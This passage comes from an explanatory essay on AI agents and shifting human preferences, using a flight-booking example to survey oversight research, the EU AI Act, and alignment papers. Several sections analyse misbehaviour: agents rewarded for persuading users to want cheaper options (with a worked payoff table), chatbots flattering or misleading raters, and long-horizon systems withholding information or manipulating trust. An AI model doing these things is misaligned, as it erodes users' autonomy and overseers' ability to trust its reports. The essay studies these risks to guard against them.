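With 12 participants, most of these differences could be due to chance, and even the rise in confidence is barely statistically significant. Participants could also search the web and do the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the display's benefits. The study leaves open whether better displays can work, but it shows that designers need to test whether people catch more mistakes, because speed and confidence can improve even when error detection doesn't.

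The list of assumptions still seems worth keeping. Participants in the second and third studies valued it, and it could help with the flight. A tick beside "cheapest fare found" would be accurate for fare A but no use to someone who dislikes layovers. They would need to see "assumed that a 20-hour layover is acceptable".

### AI help for reviewers

Another approach is to give reviewers AI help where they are weak and leave them the work they do better than AI. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues propose this as a form of amplified oversight, which means using AI to extend what people can judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) explains that people and AI together can outperform either alone only if they make different mistakes and there is some way to exploit the difference.

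One way to divide reviewing between an AI and a person is by how confident the AI is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI checks 100 bookings. It is confident about 80 of them and judges 98% of those correctly, but it judges only 60% of the other 20 correctly. A person would judge 85% of either group correctly. The AI alone would get about 90 bookings right, and the person alone would get 85. If the AI handles the 80 and the person handles the 20, they get about 95 right. The gain over the AI alone disappears if the person also finds the uncertain cases hard and gets only 60% of them right.

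In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied how people and AI can work together to check facts in AI output. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. An AI assistant also made the human raters more accurate. People relied on it too much when it showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence.

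This fits the results from Magentic-UI, where the tick marks worked as verdicts. For the flight, an assistant could show the details that a good approval prompt would include, without saying whether the booking is good or bad.

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers showed that people don't always add much. They are more likely to have an advantage when a decision depends on their own plans or tastes.

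Bridgers and colleagues also argue that people will always have to help judge whether AI acts in line with human values, because people are the source of information about those values. A reader commenting on the proposal objects that human answers need interpretation too, since people answer differently in different settings and may disagree with their own answers when asked about them. The reader adds that an AI good enough at predicting people could predict what a committee of reviewers would say, so the committee would not need to meet.

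Bridgers and colleagues accept that people can misjudge their own values, and suggest careful deliberation, diverse experts and AI assistance to improve people's answers. On the point about prediction, they ask how anyone would know the AI's predictions were right without asking people. They also note that values change, so a prediction that was once accurate may no longer be.

That is a good reason to keep consulting people, but it doesn't settle which of their answers to use. Even if an AI correctly predicted that a traveller would approve fare A and later regret it, someone would still have to decide whether the approval or the regret should guide the next booking.

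### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the oversight that providers must build into high-risk systems has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Besides being able to override the system's output and stop it safely, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly
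- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard its output

The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that requiring this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer, and that the test should be whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports its point.

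Awareness of automation bias is probably the hardest of these requirements to design for. A provider's warning that the system makes mistakes may not be enough. Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues received much the same warning about the automatic check and still missed most of the silent defects. The researchers suggest that systems could instead point out which requirements nobody has tested, though they haven't tried this. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect the legal duty to conflict with developers' time-saving shortcuts.

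The EU postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. A company selling an agent that ranks job applicants has until then to show that the people using it can oversee it effectively.

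## Preferences that form or change during the interaction

Clarifying questions, approval steps and reviews depend on the user's answers, but sometimes the user has no answer ready and works one out only because the agent asked.

### How a question can change the answer

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one.

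Anyone with a fixed value for each bet would put the higher price on the one they picked. But when students picked the safer bet, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time. The opposite reversal, picking the long shot and then pricing the safer bet higher, happened only 6% of the time. Every time they picked a safer bet, 127 of the students priced the long shot higher.

Carelessness probably wouldn't produce such a lopsided pattern, and students who reversed had rated their preferences just as strong as the other students had. Lichtenstein and Slovic think asking for a price draws attention to money. People start from the $16 prize and adjust downwards, whereas a choice between two bets offers no such starting point.

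In a later experiment, 14 men played similar bets for real money. They went through all the bets three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round. They still reversed in the expected direction 56% of the time, compared with 11% in the other direction. One student chose a nearly certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600 all three times, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points and the safer bet at 400 each time. He told Lichtenstein in an interview afterwards that he was satisfied with his bids and choices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same kind of reversal among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

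A flight agent could get similarly inconsistent answers. Suppose the user picks fare B when the agent shows both fares, but when the agent asks for a figure, the user says avoiding an hour of layover is worth $5, which would make fare A better. An agent using the exponential choice formula would have to treat one of these answers as a mistake, though the user may have given both carefully.

Small changes in wording can also affect people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on how people form preferences. In one classic experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survived rather than how many died, although the odds were the same. The questions "Would you pay $150 more to wait 17 hours less?" and "Would you wait 17 hours more to save $150?" also describe the same choice but might get different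 answers.

This is consistent with people having preferences. The bets in each pair were worth nearly the same on average, so a small shift in attention could reverse which one people preferred. A user who hates layovers would probably reject a 20-hour one however the agent phrased the question. Wording matters most for users who find A and B almost equally good, and these are also the users an agent has most reason to ask.

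### Learning from people the agent influences

Purchases, like questions, can shape preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Suppose an agent wrongly guesses that a user minds layovers and persuades them to try fare B. The user gets used to short connections and picks one next time. The agent's records now support its guess, but its recommendation helped create the preference.

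Training can make this worse by giving an agent a reason to change people. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a model in which θ, the description of what the user wants, can change over time and be affected by the agent's actions. In the usual assistance game, θ is hidden but fixed. In this model, θ covers anything that influences how a person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions.

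The agent still tries to maximize a sum of rewards, but the user may have a different θ on each trip. Unless one course of action is best under every θ the user could come to have, the designer has to decide which θ the agent should use, and therefore which version of the user it should serve.

Suppose an agent will buy a user three trips from Melbourne to Washington, choosing between fares A and B each time. At first, the user would pay $20 to avoid each hour of layover. The agent could buy B three times, or it could buy A three times and tell the user that long layovers are part of the adventure. Suppose this persuades the user, who no longer minds long layovers after the first trip.

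| Preferences used to score the trips | Agent buys B three times | Agent persuades the user and buys A three times |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the time of each trip | −$4,230 | −$4,000 |
| The user's at the end | −$4,230 | −$3,600 |
| The user's at the start | −$4,230 | −$4,800 |

If the agent scores each trip by the user's preferences at the time, persuasion costs $190 on the first trip and gains $210 on each later one, because a user who doesn't mind layovers is cheaper to satisfy. Persuasion therefore comes out ahead from the second trip. If the agent uses the user's final preferences, persuasion comes out ahead even for a single trip, as long as the user has changed by the time they give their verdict. The agent does better by leaving the user alone only if it uses the user's starting preferences.

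These sums rely on a dollar measuring the same amount of satisfaction before and after the change. They could also be the same whether the user was manipulated or helped. A therapist who cured the user's dread of airports could produce the same table, and most people would be glad of the cure. Carroll and colleagues note that their own examples could be retold, with the same mathematics, so that the influence seems welcome.

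### Eight rules and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences count.

| Rule | Preferences that count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | Ignores any objection the agent can talk the user out of |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Holds people to wishes they have outgrown |
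| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had at each moment without the agent | Gives no weight to improvements the agent could bring about |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Often leaves the agent nothing to do |
| Myopic | The user's now, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | Those the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which those are |
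| Unambiguous | All those the user could come to have | Often leaves the agent nothing to do |

Some of these rules resemble current practice. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time roughly follow the real-time rule. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training chatbots on people's ratings is similar to the final rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when the chatbot may already have flattered or misled them.

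The initial rule can trap people in their initial preferences, although it looks safe in the flight example. In another of the paper's examples, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob is already one when the system learns his preferences, the initial rule makes the system keep showing him conspiracy material and draw him back if he loses interest.

An agent that follows the initial rule can also cause people to lose the preferences it serves. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The agent would make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he became. The natural-shifts rule leads to the same mistake, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the agent.

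Planning less far ahead removes some bad incentives and adds others. An agent that considered only the first trip, and the user's preferences at the time, would buy B. But a recommender system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, which gets the click but makes users trust the system less later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But longer planning is also risky. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases where preferences can change once and permanently, the real-time rule always favours causing the change if the agent plans far enough ahead and the change raises the long-run average reward.

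The constrained rule forbids the agent from altering how the user's preferences develop. Since θ includes beliefs, the rule could stop a flight agent from explaining that fare A is two separate tickets. The explanation might give the user a preference they would not have formed otherwise.

The unambiguous rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows influence only if every version of the user would be at least as well off as without the agent. Suppose that, left alone, the user would book a $1,300 flight with a 7-hour layover. Compared with that flight, fare A is $160 worse for the user as they are now, so the rule forbids it. Fare B is $30 better for the user as they are now, but $50 worse for the version of them the agent could create, who cares only about price, so the rule forbids B too. The agent can't buy either ticket, and B is ruled out only because of preferences that the user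 doesn't have and that only the agent could give them.

Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it. That criticism is fair, but the rule does allow some actions. If the user would otherwise have paid $1,400 for a flight with a 3-hour layover, B would save them $50 whatever they thought of layovers, so the agent could buy it.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a neat solution exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage, without any theory of which wishes should count, to help friends whose wishes change.

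### The case against preferences as the target

Some critics conclude that an agent shouldn't aim at preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build preferences out of reasons and values, so an agent that learns only the preferences won't know how they extend to new situations. Suppose two users with the same past choices both pick fare B, one because airport benches hurt their back and the other because they have to get back to work. If the airline starts offering a free hotel room during A's long layover, the first user might switch to A, but the second would not.

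People may also have values that they can't put on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. Someone might prefer neither country without being indifferent between them, since a little more money on one side wouldn't settle the choice. No single reward function can represent such preferences.

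They propose that an agent should instead meet standards suited to its role, such as general assistant or travel agent, which the people affected would negotiate. A travel agent might have to mention that a fare is two separate tickets, whether or not the user has ever cared about that. The standards might also forbid an agent from talking users into liking whatever is cheapest to provide.

An agent that gets more reward from easy requests has a reason to persuade users to make them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest building agents that rank outcomes within a given series of tasks but have no preference between one series and another. Such agents would have no reason to steer what users ask for, but it isn't clear how to build them at scale.

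Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a related objection to assistance games. An agent in such a game can be unsure which reward function a person has, but not whether they have one. Suppose an agent assigns a 50% chance that the user values an hour at $0 and a 50% chance that they value it at $20. Whatever the user says, the two probabilities must add up to one. If the user picks B and then values an hour at $5, the agent can shift its belief back and forth, but it can't conclude that the user had no fixed value.

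The rest of Spizzirri's argument combines three older philosophical problems. Facts about what people choose don't establish what anyone ought to do. Values such as liberty and equality may have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held. And an AI system can change the world enough that its description of people's values no longer fits. For example, an assistant trained to get consent might build such a warm relationship with users that they approve things they would once have refused. Their approval would still count as consent under the definition the assistant was trained on, but it would no longer protect them.

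On this view, the trouble starts when a description of values stops changing with the people it describes. Retraining an agent every few months only replaces an old snapshot with a newer one. Spizzirri wants systems whose values keep developing through interaction, but leaves their design to later papers and accepts that such systems may not be possible. The argument also depends on Berlin's claim that people cannot always trade one value against another, so someone who disagrees with Berlin can reject much of it.

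### A defence of preferences

Defenders of preference-based methods can reply that buying a plane ticket rarely involves a conflict between liberty and equality, and the critics largely agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count travel planning among the tasks where a reward function is reasonable, because people usually know how to trade cost against comfort. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor. An agent that buys one ticket and asks before paying fits both descriptions.

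The agent also has to buy something, and a standard for good travel agents would still leave it to weigh $150 against 17 hours. If the user's preferences don't decide that tradeoff, somebody else's will. Airlines and booking sites would presumably want to influence any negotiated standard. Serving the user's own preferences, even if they are unsteady, at least limits how far other people can substitute theirs.

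Designers can also build some of the missing doubt into the model. An agent could allow for the possibility that a user has no exact value for an hour of layover, only a range, say from $5 to $20. Fare A is better at the bottom of the range and fare B at the top. The agent would then stop asking for an exact figure, show the user both fares in full and let them decide. This gives up the single reward function, as Spizzirri's objection requires, but keeps the user's preferences as the target.

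The defence works well for a single purchase. It is less convincing for an agent that has booked someone's travel for ten years, because by then the agent will have helped form the preferences it consults.

### Helping users discover what they want

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train language models to help users who don't yet know what they want. For instance, someone who can't say what tone an essay should have may see a very emotional draft and realize they want something more restrained. The approach has been tested in experiments with people.

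Their method trains a model with a simulated user whose wishes form a tree. The user might know only that a poem should include an animal at first. Below that in the tree is "a pet", and below that are "a cat" and "indoors". The simulated user can't ask for anything they haven't discovered. They discover a wish when the model shows them an example that satisfies it or asks about it specifically, and several near misses can also together lead to a discovery. The model earns one point for each new discovery and loses up to one point if its reply is too long.

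Kim and colleagues trained two small open models on creative writing, technical writing and drawing. In creative writing, Qwen3-8B uncovered 35% of the simulated users' wishes before training, 39% when prompted to help users discover what they wanted, and 45% after the most extensive training. These figures exclude wishes that all or none of the models uncovered. The same prompt made the other model, Llama 3.1, slightly worse, because Llama mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Training didn't help Llama uncover more wishes in technical writing, where the models varied conventions that every article needed.

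Models trained only on creative writing also did better on a mixed set of new tasks that included travel plans. They uncovered up to 55% of the wishes, compared with 49% for the best untrained version. A flight agent built this way would ask fewer open questions. It might show two fares and a route with a night in a hotel, then see which details the user reacted to.

Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model and 72% for the one with the special prompt. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between the trained and ordinary models was one person. Some participants said the trained model anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming or said it changed too much.

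The researchers also checked how often people reversed a preference, which their method assumes doesn't happen. They found a real reversal in only 4 of the 75 conversations. That is reassuring for short writing tasks, but these took about 15 minutes, so the result is weak evidence about tastes that change over months.

A more serious limitation, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that they model people discovering preferences, not constructing them. The tree exists before the conversation begins, so during training the model can only uncover preferences the simulated user already has and can't gain by creating new ones. It might still create new preferences in a real user, and a high satisfaction rating wouldn't show whether a preference had been uncovered or created.

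### Protecting the ability to choose

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems can reshape people's intentions, so serving those intentions isn't enough. They define agency as people's power to control their present and future goals. They want AI systems to protect it as a separate objective, so that an agent can't accept a loss of future choice just because the user is content.

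A flight agent following this proposal would keep showing the user different kinds of flights, even after years of buying the same kind. It would also make sure the user could still book a trip without the agent. The user might find this mildly annoying, which is why the objective has to be separate from their satisfaction.

The evidence for the proposal comes from simple simulations with no human participants. AI systems recommended actions to simulated people without lying or coercion, but small random biases could still grow and narrow what those people did. When the systems could also affect people's values, they sometimes changed those values drastically, even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than everything else acting on the simulated people. Mitelut and colleagues suggest a fixed limit on how much an AI system may influence values.

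Their main concern is AI systems far more capable than people. They argue that AI systems, not humans, will increasingly have to judge which actions preserve human agency. This is awkward for the proposal, because people would then depend on an AI system's judgment about whether they were still in control.

### Proposals that remain arguments

Kanwal and Tran accept that agents will influence preferences and ask how to govern that influence. They propose letting an agent improve the user's well-being only within five constraints:

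- It shouldn't create lasting conflict between the user's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The user should be able to endorse the whole course of events at the end.
- The agent shouldn't shift the user's preferences too far or too fast, compared with some baseline.
- It shouldn't make the user's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the user wants, it should keep their options open.

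The agent that talked its user out of minding layovers would pass the endorsement test, since the user ends up happy with fare A. It would also pass the accuracy test if it said nothing false. But it lowered the value the user places on an hour from $20 to $0, so limiting such changes to, say, $5 per trip would stop it. The constraints are more useful together than separately, because an agent can pass the endorsement test by changing what the user wants.

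The same limit would stop the therapist who cured a fear of airports, unless the designer chose a different baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest, for example, that an educational system might use a human tutor's influence as its baseline. They leave open how to measure a shift in preferences and where to set the limits, and they haven't tested the framework. They also say systems with little lasting influence may not need the framework, which would probably exempt an agent that someone uses for one holiday.

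*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 70 researchers to argue that developers should optimize the whole interaction between a person and an AI system, not single replies. In its example, a programmer trusts a coding assistant, becomes cautious after it makes mistakes, and relies on it again once it proves reliable. An assistant trained on the whole interaction might admit doubt, which could be less satisfying to the programmer at that moment but would lead them to check the right things.

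A flight agent of this kind might say it hasn't confirmed whether the user needs a visa for the stopover, even if that makes it look less competent. Its reward would depend on how the trip turned out and on whether the user still checked its work when they needed to.

Chen and colleagues recognize that an AI system rewarded for long-run results might withhold information or manipulate people's trust to get them, and they say the approach needs careful study for this reason. Carroll and colleagues' theorem suggests that the danger is real, because planning over a longer interaction gives an agent more time to benefit from changing its user's preferences. A flight agent rewarded this way might learn to admit what it hasn't checked, or it might learn to get users to stop minding layovers so that they rarely complain.
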